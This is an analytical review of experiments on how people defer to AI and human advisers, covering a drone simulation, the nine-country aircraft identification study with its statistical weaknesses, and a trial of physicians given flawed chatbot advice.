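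The drone robot's verdicts were independent in this sense, so participants could in principle have used the same method. Suppose a participant is 95% sure of an answer and the robot disagrees. A random robot would disagree half the time, but a 90% accurate one would disagree only 14% of the time. That single disagreement multiplies the odds that the robot is random rather than 90% accurate by about 3.6, which is stronger evidence than the whole count of twelve. A participant with two or three very clear memories that the robot contradicted could have had good reason to ignore its advice.

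The robot probably contradicted most participants only a few times when they felt sure of their answers, because they were generally unsure and had just twelve trials to learn from. Holbrook and colleagues' argument therefore has some force against participants who kept deferring after the robot had contradicted answers they felt sure of, but little against those who were unsure throughout. The public data could show how many participants were in each group, and whether people deferred less after the robot had contradicted a confident answer.

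### Costly outcomes and unreasonable choices

Fok and Weld distinguish two ways of judging whether someone has relied on an AI appropriately. Under outcome-graded reliance, following the AI is appropriate only if its answer turns out to be right. Under strategy-graded reliance, following it is appropriate if the person could expect the AI to do better than they would, even if its answer turns out to be wrong.

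Fok and Weld prefer the second. Going to the best doctor in the world is appropriate even if the treatment fails. A bank might receive two identical loan applications, with the same AI recommendation for both, and then see one borrower repay and the other default. If we grade by outcome, the bank was right to follow the AI in one case and wrong in the other, although it had no way of telling them apart. In their last example, a person with 60% accuracy defers to an AI with 99.999% accuracy on a question the AI happens to get wrong. They think deferring was obviously appropriate.

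Researchers still often judge reliance by its outcome. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, and appropriate reliance as distinguishing correct from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. On this view, someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system is only complying, even if the results are good. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it as over-reliance whenever a person changes a correct first answer after receiving wrong advice.

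The aircraft experiments use both standards. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias relative to the algorithm's reliability, which is a standard for a person's strategy. But the West Point repetition codes each round by its outcome.

These standards can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose a person who is right 72% of the time has an aid that is right 90% of the time, and switches at every disagreement, which is the best policy if nothing else distinguishes one round from another. In 1,000 rounds there would be about 324 disagreements. Switching would correct 252 wrong answers and change 72 right answers to wrong ones. A researcher coding by outcome would count 72 cases of automation bias and none of algorithm aversion, so this person would appear biased towards the machine. Someone who never switched would show no automation bias, but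 would make 180 more mistakes.

Outcomes still matter, even when an operator had good reason to follow the advice. Following wrong advice can kill a civilian, and an army deciding whether to use a system needs to know how often this will happen. Outcomes are also easier to measure than beliefs. Researchers can use them to assess the harm the advice caused, but they need a separate argument to show that the person who received it was at fault.

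Guo and colleagues formally define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own choice. In the drone task, this is the reversal rate. The appropriate level of reliance is that of a perfectly rational person who knows how the cases and recommendations came about and wants the best expected result. People over-rely on the AI if they are above that level and under-rely on it if they are below.

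When the robot's advice is random and a participant's memory is better than chance, the appropriate reversal rate is zero, so by this definition participants over-relied on the robot. But the definition assumes a rational person who knows that the robot is random, and participants didn't know this. Their reversal rates show how far they were from the best policy for someone with that knowledge, not how well they used the information they had.

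Guo and colleagues also separate two reasons why a person might do worse than the rational ideal. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases, even if the overall rate is reasonable. To measure them, they calculate the best score a rational person could achieve while following the AI exactly as often as the participants did. Reliance loss is the gap between the unrestricted ideal and this score, and discrimination loss is the gap between this score and the participants' actual score.

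They applied this to three earlier experiments with real AI recommendations. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test. They followed the AI more often than they should have, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI that was consistently better than they were. Always following the AI would have been almost the best possible policy, so accepting its advice often was not a mistake.

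The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, is relevant to the design of the drone and aircraft tasks because it varied when people saw the AI's recommendation. Some saw it only after predicting whether a defendant would be rearrested, and others saw it straight away. Those who predicted first came closer to the appropriate level of reliance, although they were slightly worse at choosing which recommendations to follow. This supports Dzindolet and colleagues' view that committing to an answer first protects people against excessive deference. It also suggests that drone participants might have deferred even more if the robot had given its advice first.

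Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can't call people's decisions biased unless the experiment gave them enough information for a perfectly rational person to find the best choice. If people see a weather forecast and decide to take an umbrella, they haven't made a mistake just because the researchers' simulation then produces no rain. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, and their standard applied to 39. The original researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions from all 39, but only ten of the experiments gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

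The drone experiments would fail this test too. Participants knew which answers they could give, but not how often the robot was right, and its claim to process images was false. The researchers also gave them no rule for scoring mistakes, since students received course credit and online participants a flat $4.50. By Hullman and colleagues' standard, the experiments can show that the robot's disagreement caused people to change their answers and become less accurate, but not that people made poor use of what they knew.

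Holbrook and colleagues could answer that they withheld this information on purpose to model ambiguity, where a person lacks important facts and doesn't know the odds, because many serious decisions are like that. This is a good reason to run the experiment, but it doesn't answer the objection. As Hullman and colleagues argue, when researchers leave participants to guess how reliable an AI is, they are partly testing whether those guesses match a number the researchers chose. Holbrook and colleagues chose 50%, so participants who guessed higher looked credulous. If the robot had been right 90% of the time, participants who behaved the same way would have looked too stubborn.

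"Overtrust" is accurate if it means only that participants trusted the robot to do more than it could. The experiments do not show that this trust was unreasonable, except perhaps for people who kept deferring after the robot had contradicted several answers they were sure of.

This distinction affects which remedies might help. Holbrook and colleagues suggest "cognitive forcing", meaning measures that make people think harder, such as a period of deliberation before they receive the AI's advice. Guo and colleagues think this might help people who know how accurate an AI is but do not make the effort to use that knowledge. For people who are wrong about the AI's accuracy, they suggest telling them its measured accuracy. The drone participants seem to have needed this information more than extra time, since they could already study the photograph for as long as they liked.

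### The missing human adviser

Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people have a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. But every adviser in the drone experiments was a robot, so the results cannot show that this tendency is specific to AI.

Psychologists have long used the same advice-and-revision design, which they call the judge-advisor system, to study how people take advice from each other. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), researchers have since applied it to AI, and these studies became much more common around 2020.

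Some influences that psychologists have found between people may also have affected participants in the drone task. Pescetelli and Yeung cite earlier research in which confident people had more influence in groups, and in which people settled disagreements by relative confidence, regardless of who was more accurate. People do come to distrust a confident but unreliable witness, at least when they can easily find out that the witness was wrong. The robot's repeated objections may have made it seem confident, and participants could never find out that it was wrong. A human adviser might have benefited in the same way.

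The participants' motives don't settle the question either. Holbrook and colleagues infer that people followed the robot because they thought it competent, which is also an ordinary reason for following a human. People can also take advice while doubting its source, as earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) indicates, so a high reversal rate doesn't prove that participants had special faith in machines.

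A suitable comparison would pair some participants with a human who spoke the same lines and disagreed in the same trials. If these participants also reversed their answers in about 60% of disagreements, the effect would be one of advice in general, whereas a rate of only 30% would mean that the robot had an additional influence. Pearson and colleagues' experiment with faces makes the 60% result more plausible.

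Even if people follow a robot much more often than a human, the reason might be that they believe machines are better at classifying images. If that belief is reasonable, they are applying the rule about *p* and *q* correctly, with a higher *q* for the robot. To find out whether the label "AI" has an effect of its own, researchers have to vary who gives the advice and, separately, how competent the adviser is supposed to be. Horowitz and Kahn varied both in their aircraft experiment.

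## The nine-country aircraft experiment: advice from an algorithm or a human analyst

Horowitz and Kahn compared a machine's advice with a person's, which the drone simulations had not done. They ran their experiment in 2022, and *International Studies Quarterly* published it in 2024. About 9,000 adults tried to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones, with advice from an "AI algorithm" in some rounds and a "human analyst" in others.

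Respondents identified aircraft but never decided whether to fire on one, so the experiment tests threat identification, which comes before any decision to use force. In a real war, a wrong identification could lead an air force to shoot down its own plane. Horowitz and Kahn had no civilian version of the task for comparison, so they cannot say whether the military setting made people more or less willing to take advice. They suggest adding a civilian version in future research.

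### The respondents

Three of the nine countries were in East Asia (China, Japan and South Korea) and four in Europe (Britain, France, Sweden and Russia). The other two were Australia and the United States. The Chinese and Russian samples included only people in cities. The average age was about 46, and 52% of respondents were women.

Horowitz and Kahn chose countries that differed in region and political system but were all active in AI. In a 2021 ranking by Stanford University, the United States, China, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom were in the top ten, and Japan, France and Sweden were in the top twenty. Russia ranked lower but had declared that it wanted to become a leader in AI.

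Earlier research on automation bias often focused on pilots or other narrow groups. Horowitz and Kahn preferred the general public partly because specialists' training might complicate comparisons between countries. They also cite research, including Philip Tetlock's work on political judgment, in which experts and ordinary people made decisions of similar quality. Tetlock's work is a doubtful guide here because people can be trained to recognise an aircraft from the shape of its wings.

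### From the practice rounds to the final answer

Respondents first learned to recognise their own country's aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They then did five practice rounds with no time limit and nothing hidden. After each round they found out whether they had been right, to give them a sense of how good they were at the task.

Ten more rounds followed. In the first five, respondents had 10 seconds to answer, and the aircraft's features were partly obscured. In the last five, they had 7 seconds, and one of the three features was completely hidden. Kahn and colleagues, who later repeated the experiment with West Point cadets, explain that nobody could verify the answer from the picture in these harder rounds.

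After their first answer, respondents read a short text on the screen about how a team member had identified the airplane. They might learn, for example, that a human analyst who was still in training had identified it as friendly. They then saw a reminder of their first answer and gave a final one. The adviser had no voice or body and, unlike the drone robot, did not object a second time if someone kept the first answer.

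Horowitz and Kahn varied three things about the advice:

- It came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- The aid was high-confidence or low-confidence. The text described a high-confidence aid as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions, and a low-confidence aid as still being tested and trained.
- The advice was right or wrong.

These choices give eight kinds of advice, and rounds without advice were a ninth condition. Apart from naming the adviser, the wording was the same for the algorithm and the analyst. The computer picked a condition at random for each round, so the same person could get advice from a well-tested algorithm in one round and an inexperienced analyst in the next. All nine conditions came up about equally often, so roughly 10,000 of the 90,160 rounds had no advice.

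The high-confidence and low-confidence aids were both right half the time, like the drone robot, so any difference in how people treated them came from how the aids were described.

### How often respondents switched

Respondents changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. The average respondent received advice in about nine rounds and changed about two answers.

This 23% is a switching rate, so it isn't comparable with the 58.3% and 67.3% reversal rates from the drone simulations.

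A rough conversion is possible. The advice was right half the time and so contradicted respondents about half the time. If *a* is again the share of answers that people changed after agreement, then

reversal rate = (0.23 − 0.5 × *a*) / 0.5 = 0.46 − *a*.

If almost nobody switched after agreement, respondents reversed their answers in about 46% of disagreements. This figure is an estimate, since Horowitz and Kahn report their main results as switching rates, and an upper limit. In the drone simulations, people switched after only 1 or 2% of agreements, but the rate may have been higher in the aircraft experiment because some people click through online surveys carelessly. If it was 5%, the reversal rate was 41%.

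Aircraft respondents therefore seem to have yielded to the advice less often than drone participants, but the gap is much smaller than the figures of 23% and 58% suggest. The drone robot talked to people and repeated its objection, whereas aircraft respondents read a line or two of text. Being reminded of their first answer may also have encouraged aircraft respondents to keep it.

### Respondents were close to guessing

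On average, respondents got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%. Someone who tossed a coin each time would average 2.5.

An accuracy of 53% is surprisingly low for practice rounds with no time limit and nothing hidden. The West Point cadets later got 77% of their practice rounds right, so the task was not impossible. Some respondents may have misunderstood the instructions or not tried very hard. Others may have needed the practice rounds to learn the three features, and would then have been more accurate by the end of practice than at the start. But the rounds that followed were harder, so there is little reason to think that first answers there were much better than 53%.

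People this unsure of the right answer often had good reason to take advice, because an aid that was right a little more than half the time would be more accurate than they were. Respondents could reasonably expect that level of accuracy from an aid with "extensive testing and training", and perhaps even from one still in training. When asked about AI, 46% of respondents agreed that it is, on balance, more accurate than humans.

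By this standard, many respondents should have switched at nearly every disagreement, but on average they switched less than half the time. The 23% could therefore equally reflect too little deference or too much, depending on what each person believed about the aid. The experiment did not measure those beliefs round by round.

Following the advice also did little harm to accuracy. If respondents were right 53% of the time at first, then in 100 disagreements they would have been right 53 times by always keeping their answer and 47 times by always switching. At a reversal rate of 46%, accuracy falls by less than three percentage points, compared with about 18 points in the first drone experiment, because most aircraft respondents knew little to begin with.

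The low scores also affect how to interpret the 23% switching rate as a measure of automation bias, because the rate counts corrections as well as new mistakes. If respondents were right 53% of the time and switched equally readily whether they were right or wrong, then of the 23 switches in every 100 advised rounds, about 11 would be corrections and about 12 would be cases of giving up a right answer to follow wrong advice. Horowitz and Kahn often discuss higher switching as more automation bias, but it is safer to read their results as evidence of what makes people more willing to take advice.

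### Whether it mattered that the adviser was an AI

Among the high-confidence aids, respondents switched most often for the human analyst. Among the low-confidence aids, they switched more often for the AI algorithm.

Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people hold humans and machines to different standards. People have the most confidence in a thoroughly trained human. But when the adviser is still in training, they may prefer an unfinished algorithm to an inexperienced person, because they expect the person to make human errors.

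This explanation is plausible, but the pattern is probably very small. For the ranking to flip this way, the description of the aid's testing must have mattered more for the analyst than for the algorithm. But in Horowitz and Kahn's regressions, which estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, a high-confidence description raised switching by 1.6 percentage points for the analyst and 1.7 for the algorithm. Rounding and the other variables in the model could hide a slightly larger effect for the analyst, but not a much larger one.

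Another of their regressions estimates the effect of AI advice at 4.5 percentage points, but this does not appear to show that people favoured the algorithm. The regression covers all 90,160 rounds, including the 10,000 or so without advice, in which nobody could switch. It apparently counts those as rounds in which people kept their answers, so it compares the algorithm with a mixture of human advice and no advice. That comparison would produce a gap of four to five points even if the algorithm and the analyst were equally persuasive.

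Kahn and colleagues separately analysed the 702 survey respondents who had attended university and were 25 or younger, to compare them with the cadets. This group switched in 12.1% of rounds with AI advice and 11.1% of rounds with human advice, and here too the kind of adviser made no statistically significant difference. With some 6,000 advised rounds, though, chance alone could produce or conceal a gap of one or two percentage points. Kahn and colleagues do not explain why they give the group's overall switching rate as 11.6% in their discussion but as 23% in their summary statistics.

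Another weakness of the comparison is that respondents may have had very different ideas of how well each adviser would perform after training, even though the wording was identical. "Training" an analyst means teaching a person, while "training" an algorithm means adjusting it using data. Stating an accuracy, such as "right in 80% of past cases", would have made the two easier to compare.

Still, the results make it less likely that the drone participants deferred mainly because their adviser was a machine. Respondents in the aircraft experiment took advice from an algorithm and a human at nearly the same rate, as people did in Pearson and colleagues' experiment with faces. But the "human analyst" was only a label on a screen, and a real colleague who disagreed aloud twice might have been more persuasive than either the analyst or the robot.

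### What made people more likely to switch

The table gives estimates from Horowitz and Kahn's regressions, in percentage points of the switching rate.

| | AI advice | Human advice |
|---|---|---|
| Harder round instead of easier round | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| High-confidence aid instead of low-confidence aid | +1.7 | +1.6 |
| Each additional practice round right | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| Woman instead of man | +3.5 | +3.4 |

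These effects are statistically significant, but with 80,000 advised rounds even a small effect can be. If they came entirely from rounds in which the aid disagreed, the effects on the reversal rate would be about twice as large, so the high-confidence description would add a little over three percentage points to a rate of about 46%. Together with the respondent's age, education and country, the factors in the table explain only about 1.5% of the variation in switching, partly because the regressions leave out whether the aid disagreed, which probably mattered most.

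Respondents switched more in the harder rounds, which is consistent with people relying more on advice when they can see less. But the harder rounds always came last, when respondents may have been tired or used to taking advice, and the experiment cannot separate these effects from difficulty. More switching was also reasonable in rounds where the picture did not contain enough information to answer the question.

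The effect of practice scores is clearer in the raw averages. Respondents who got no practice rounds right switched in more than 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. The best scorers switched about 20% of the time when advised by a high-confidence algorithm and 16% when advised by a low-confidence one, while low scorers switched about equally often for both. This makes sense if the scores affected people's confidence in their own skill, because someone who feels skilled should listen only to a very good aid.

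The high-confidence human analyst, who was well trained, was an exception. Respondents switched their answers on this analyst's advice about 24% of the time, whatever their practice score.

Horowitz and Kahn use the practice score to measure self-confidence, which is reasonable because respondents saw how they had done. The score is a much poorer measure of skill. Its standard deviation was 1.21, and pure guessing would produce 1.12, so most of the differences between people were luck. If 9,000 people guessed in all five rounds, about 280 would get a perfect score. I roughly estimate from the spread of the scores that people who got all five right would average only about 62% in further rounds of the same kind. Many of those who trusted themselves after practice were probably less skilled than they thought, and could have benefited from a good adviser.

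Horowitz and Kahn report that attitudes to AI also made a difference. They built a trust score from seven statements, including "I find artificial intelligence sinister" and "Artificial intelligence is exciting". Respondents with below-average trust treated high-confidence and low-confidence algorithms much the same, while those with above-average trust switched substantially more often when the algorithm was high-confidence. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people care about how well a system has been tested only once they are willing to trust the technology.

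If that is right, publishing test results would do little to persuade people who distrust AI in general. But this evidence is weaker than the evidence on the aid's description, because Horowitz and Kahn could not assign trust at random. Respondents also answered the questions about AI after the ten rounds, so the task may have influenced their answers. About 1,600 respondents have no trust score, probably because they answered "don't know" to some statements.

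The regressions also do not clearly support the claim that people with more positive views of AI follow its advice more. In four models of the AI rounds that control for people's background in AI, those with more positive attitudes were estimated to be slightly less likely to switch when the AI advised it, though the effect is clearly distinguishable from zero in only one model. The attitude variable may be scored in reverse, or the relationship may be too uneven for a single number to capture, since Horowitz and Kahn found that switching did not rise steadily with trust. They found a similarly uneven relationship between switching and knowledge of AI, the main subject of their study.

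### Differences between countries

Horowitz and Kahn chose the sample partly to allow comparisons across cultures, but their main results pool all nine countries and don't give switching rates for each one. Their regressions include a term for each country, with the United States as the baseline. These terms keep average differences between countries from distorting the other estimates, but they don't show whether Japanese respondents, for example, reacted to the AI label differently from French ones. The pooled averages could hide a preference for the algorithm in one country and for the analyst in another.

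An even split would give about 1,000 respondents per country and nearly 9,000 advised rounds, which should be enough to detect differences of two or three percentage points in average switching. Comparisons with China and Russia would need more care, because people in cities may differ from the rest of the population in education and experience of AI.

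## How reliance rises and falls with knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn designed the aircraft experiment mainly to find out whether people who know more about AI rely on it more or less. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, people who know a little would rely on it too much, and people who know a lot would rely on it about as much as they should.

Horowitz and Kahn concluded that their results strongly support this prediction. Respondents with middling scores for AI background switched slightly more often on an algorithm's advice than those with very low scores. It is much less certain that switching falls again among the most knowledgeable people, or that they used the advice better.

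### Why a little knowledge might be worse than none

The prediction comes from research on how beginners judge themselves. In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued that people who are bad at something often fail to notice, because they lack the skill to recognise their own mistakes. This became known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. In 2018, Carmen Sanchez and Dunning described a "beginner's bubble", in which people who have learned a little about a subject become overconfident.

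Horowitz and Kahn apply this to AI. Someone with no experience of a new technology may fear or reject it, while someone with a little experience may feel that they understand it without having learned where it fails. Their example is a large language model that invents an article and attributes it to a real author. A person who knows that these models do this can check the reference, but one who has only seen the model do well may not think to.

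The researchers registered the experiment and its hypotheses in advance, which makes it less likely that they built a theory around a chance pattern in the data.

### The AI background index

After the ten aircraft rounds, respondents answered questions about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined the answers into an AI background index, which runs from 0 to 1. The appendix to Kahn and colleagues' West Point paper gives the wording of the questions.

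| Component | Weight | What the questions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1/5 | Two quiz questions, on what AI is and what types of it exist |
| Familiarity | 2/5 | Exposure to the topic, from never having heard of AI to extensive experience in AI research |
| Experience | 2/5 | Programming, use of nine kinds of technology such as translation apps and self-driving cars, and whether the respondent thought each one used AI |

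Most respondents scored low. The average was 0.23, half scored below about 0.20, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31. The highest score was 0.86.

Horowitz and Kahn gave knowledge the smallest weight because the quiz was so hard that only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both questions correctly. One of the questions, about the types of AI, may also have been unfair to experts. The intended answer is presumably "Supervised, Unsupervised and Reinforcement Learning", but these are types of machine learning, which is only one branch of AI, so a specialist could reasonably have chosen "None of the above".

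With these weights, the index measures exposure to AI more than understanding of it. A person who answered both quiz questions correctly but had no familiarity or experience with AI would score 0.20, about the same as the median respondent, while someone who got both wrong could score as high as 0.80. According to the theory, however, knowledgeable people rely on AI appropriately because they understand its limits, and neither quiz question covers those limits.

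The weights are also a matter of judgment. When Kahn and colleagues reused the index with the cadets, they gave each component a weight of one third and counted a degree in science or engineering as part of experience.

### The rise and fall in switching

Horowitz and Kahn used a statistical model to predict how often people would switch after advice from an algorithm. They varied the index or one of its components and held other characteristics at their averages.

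| | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI background index | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

The model is a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of switching (the logarithm of the probability of switching divided by the probability of not switching). It includes the index, *B*, and its square:

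log-odds of switching = 1.289 × *B* − 1.547 × *B*² + other terms.

At low scores the square is tiny, so the first term dominates and switching rises. At higher scores the squared term grows faster and pulls the curve down. The curve peaks where the two effects balance, at

*B* = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547) = 0.42.

Horowitz and Kahn do not give the score at which switching peaks, but it follows from the coefficients in their 2023 preprint. It is well above 0.31, the score that three-quarters of respondents fell below. The model therefore predicts that switching rises with AI background across the range where most respondents scored. Judging by the average and spread of the scores, only about one respondent in ten scored above the peak.

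Using the same coefficients and starting from 20% at a score of zero, the model predicts the table's 16% at a score of 1.0, which nobody achieved. It predicts about 19% at 0.86, the highest score in the summary statistics, and also at 0.90, the maximum given in the preprint's text. The predicted fall within the range of real scores is therefore about six percentage points, from 25% to 19%, rather than nine.

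This also changes how the two ends of the curve compare. If the most knowledgeable people switch at a rate of 16%, they seem to switch less than complete novices. At 19%, the two groups switch almost equally often, although Horowitz and Kahn describe the novices as relatively averse to AI and the most knowledgeable as appropriately reliant on it.

AI background had little effect on most respondents. The model predicts about 23% switching at the median index score and 24% at the third quartile. A respondent's sex and the difficulty of the round both mattered more than this difference in score.

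### Whether switching really falls at high scores

A regression with a squared term can show a downturn even when the data have none. In *Two-lines*, the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn (2017) simulated relationships that rise and flatten without ever falling. The usual test often indicated a rise and fall anyway, and in some realistic cases it did so every time.

A quadratic curve cannot rise and then stay level, so one fitted to a steep rise followed by a flat stretch must eventually bend downwards. The regression minimises the overall error, so when most people have low scores, their behaviour largely determines the shape of the curve at high scores too.

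*Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) showed this with real data by reanalysing a study of 188 workers whose supervisors had rated their creativity. The original paper reported that creativity rose with AI use and then declined among the heaviest users. But 38% of the workers were near the bottom of the seven-point scale for AI use, and fewer than 10% were near the top. When Simonsohn removed the workers near the bottom, the decline among the heaviest users disappeared, although he had not changed their data.

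Scores on the AI background index are also concentrated at the low end. An invented example shows how much this could matter. In it, switching rises from 21% to 25% as scores increase to 0.25, then stays at 25%. People are spread over six scores, with about the same average and standard deviation as in the real survey. The last column gives the values from an ordinary quadratic curve fitted to these data.

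| Score | Share of people | Switching rate (invented) | Switching rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 21% | 21.1% |
| 0.15 | 31% | 23% | 23.1% |
| 0.25 | 23% | 25% | 24.5% |
| 0.35 | 13% | 25% | 25.3% |
| 0.45 | 8% | 25% | 25.6% |
| 0.65 | 5% | 25% | 24.6% |

The curve fitted to the invented data starts at 20% for a knowledge score of zero, peaks at about 26% near a score of 0.45 and drops to 17% at 1.0, even though nobody in those data switches less as their knowledge increases. Horowitz and Kahn's curve has almost the same shape, with 20% at zero, 25% at its peak and 16% at 1.0. It is therefore just as compatible with switching that levels off as with switching that falls.

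Simonsohn's alternative is to fit two straight lines, one for low scores and one for high scores. If the first slopes upwards, the second slopes downwards and both slopes are statistically significant, there is good evidence of a rise and fall. Choosing where to divide the data is difficult, so he developed a procedure that places the break where it helps the weaker line. His later paper *Two Lines* (2018) sets out the method in full. Horowitz and Kahn instead tested the squared term, which is statistically significant. This is evidence that the relationship bends, but not that it turns downwards.

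Horowitz and Kahn also plotted the raw switching rates, without fitting a quadratic curve. The rates rose to a peak near the average score, fell, and levelled out at scores above 0.31, which supports the view that the decline is real. However, the raw rates peak at a score of about 0.2, half the score at which the fitted curve peaks, so switching has already fallen where the curve is highest. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the differences between the two graphs to the control variables and other features of the model, and regard the overall pattern as consistent.

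Horowitz and Kahn found the same pattern in each of the index's three components as in the whole index, and they count this as further support for the pattern. It is weaker support than three separate studies would be, because the same people answered all the questions and Horowitz and Kahn fitted the same kind of curve each time.

Only 25 respondents got perfect scores on the knowledge quiz. Each respondent received advice from an algorithm in four or five rounds, so these 25 account for only about 110 such rounds. Chance could easily move their switching rate by seven percentage points in either direction, so these rounds are too few to distinguish the 16% that the model predicts for them from the 22% it predicts for people who knew nothing.

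The models also leave out about a third of the rounds with AI advice, apparently because they include only respondents with scores for both political views and attitude to AI. People who answered "don't know" to questions about AI probably knew less about it. If so, the models exclude many of the novices needed to measure the low-knowledge end of the curve.

### Whether knowledgeable people used the advice better

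Even if people who score high on knowledge of AI do switch less often, this would not show that they relied on the algorithm appropriately, because switching can correct a mistake as well as cause one.

Within the range of actual scores, the fitted rate of switching stays between 19% and 25%. That rate is too high for people who know the algorithm is right only half the time, and too low for people with good reason to think it highly accurate. By either standard, it would be wrong to say that only the people with the highest scores relied on the algorithm appropriately.

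Calibrated people would change their answers more often when the algorithm was right than when it was wrong. This was possible in the easier rounds, because a respondent who had seen the aircraft's features clearly could notice when the advice didn't match them.

Horowitz and Kahn looked at respondents who got fewer than three of the five practice rounds right, whom they describe as having low self-confidence. When these respondents switched their answers after the algorithm contradicted them, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose with their AI background, from around 50% to nearly 70%.

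If respondents' first answers were no better than guesses, about half of indiscriminate switches would correct a mistake. For 70% of switches to do so, respondents would have to give up wrong answers more than twice as often as right ones. An improvement that large would matter in practice, and it supports the theory better than the switching rates do.

The measure covers only the rounds in which people switched, so someone who accepted one correction and rejected five others would get a perfect score. It also depends on how accurate the first answers were. A group that was right only 30% of the time at first would reach 70% even by switching at random. Initial accuracy might be that low if some respondents had confused the friendly and enemy shapes, and those respondents would also have scored badly during practice.

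It is also unclear why the improvement should be clearest among people with low practice scores. Those scores differed largely by luck, so high and low scorers should have been similar in most other ways. Few respondents had both low practice scores and a lot of AI background, so the pattern among them could easily be a coincidence.

Kahn and colleagues later analyzed the cadets together with young members of the public and found that AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. However, they tested only for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curved one.

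### Whether knowledge was the cause

Horowitz and Kahn assigned the advice at random, but they could not assign people's knowledge of AI. Respondents who program computers or follow AI news differ from others in many ways that might affect how they respond to advice. The statistical models control for age, sex, education, political views, practice score and country, but not for how carefully people read the survey or how comfortable they are with tests.

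Carelessness alone could produce part of the curve. Someone who clicks through a survey and ticks "yes" to most questions would appear to have used many AI technologies and to know that those technologies use AI, which gives a middling score on the index. The same person might also change answers for no reason. People had to get quiz questions right to earn the highest scores, so that group would include fewer careless respondents.

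One way to check this is to fit the same curve to the rounds with a human analyst. If knowledge of AI affects how much people trust AI, the curve should be much weaker when a person gives the advice. If the curve looks the same, the index probably measures something more general, such as carelessness or openness to advice. Horowitz and Kahn fitted the curve only to rounds with an algorithm, but their data include just as many rounds with an analyst.

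Another difficulty is that the statistical models hold people's attitudes to AI constant. Respondents with more AI background tended to trust AI more, and Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that experience may affect reliance partly through attitudes. If learning about AI makes people like it more, and liking it makes them follow its advice, then comparing only people with equal attitudes removes some of the effect Horowitz and Kahn wanted to measure.

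The survey also dates from 2022, and many more people have used AI since. Kahn and colleagues argue that this makes little difference because the average person would still be in the early stages of learning about AI. If they are right and the curve is real, wider experience of AI should have moved many people towards the peak and made them slightly more inclined to defer to it.

### The Dunning-Kruger interpretation

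Horowitz and Kahn describe their result as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, which concerns how people judge their own ability. RealKM's *AI is changing the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2025) notes that the effect also includes a tendency for highly able people to underestimate themselves. To find the effect, researchers have to compare people's estimates of their ability with their actual ability.

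The aircraft experiment did not make this comparison for knowledge of AI, because it gave respondents a short quiz but did not ask how well they thought they had done. The feedback in the practice rounds may have affected their confidence in identifying aircraft, which is a different skill. Overconfidence in that skill would also have the opposite effect, because people who trust their own identifications have less reason to switch.

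The predicted curve also differs from the original Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least competent people are the most overconfident. Horowitz and Kahn expected complete novices to be cautious and people with a little knowledge to be overconfident, which is closer to the beginner's bubble.

The data might allow a partial test of the overconfidence interpretation. Familiarity is mostly self-reported, while the quiz measures what people know. Someone who claims to follow AI closely but fails the quiz may be overestimating their own understanding. If the interpretation is correct, these people should switch more than others with the same quiz score. Familiarity has the highest peak of the three components, at 29%, which may be relevant, but only a direct comparison could show that overconfidence is the reason.

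Fernandes and colleagues measured how people judged their own performance while using ChatGPT. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, the usual Dunning-Kruger pattern disappeared, and users of every skill level overestimated their performance. People who knew more about AI overestimated theirs by more.

This finding is some evidence against the idea that people who know the most about AI are the best calibrated. But a person could accept only good suggestions from ChatGPT and still overestimate their score. The people in the study were also using AI to do a task, whereas the aircraft respondents received a single verdict that they could accept or reject. The two studies would conflict directly only if the AI-literate users had also accepted more of the AI's wrong answers.

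### Physicians trained to use AI

A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested whether physicians trained in AI still follow bad advice from a chatbot. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for the trial. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically. The course dealt directly with how far to trust AI, unlike the questions about using translation apps.

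Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and was free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional medical resources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the original recommendations. The other half received versions in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

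*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares physicians who received error-free recommendations with physicians who received flawed ones. Other doctors, who did not know which group a physician was in, graded the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

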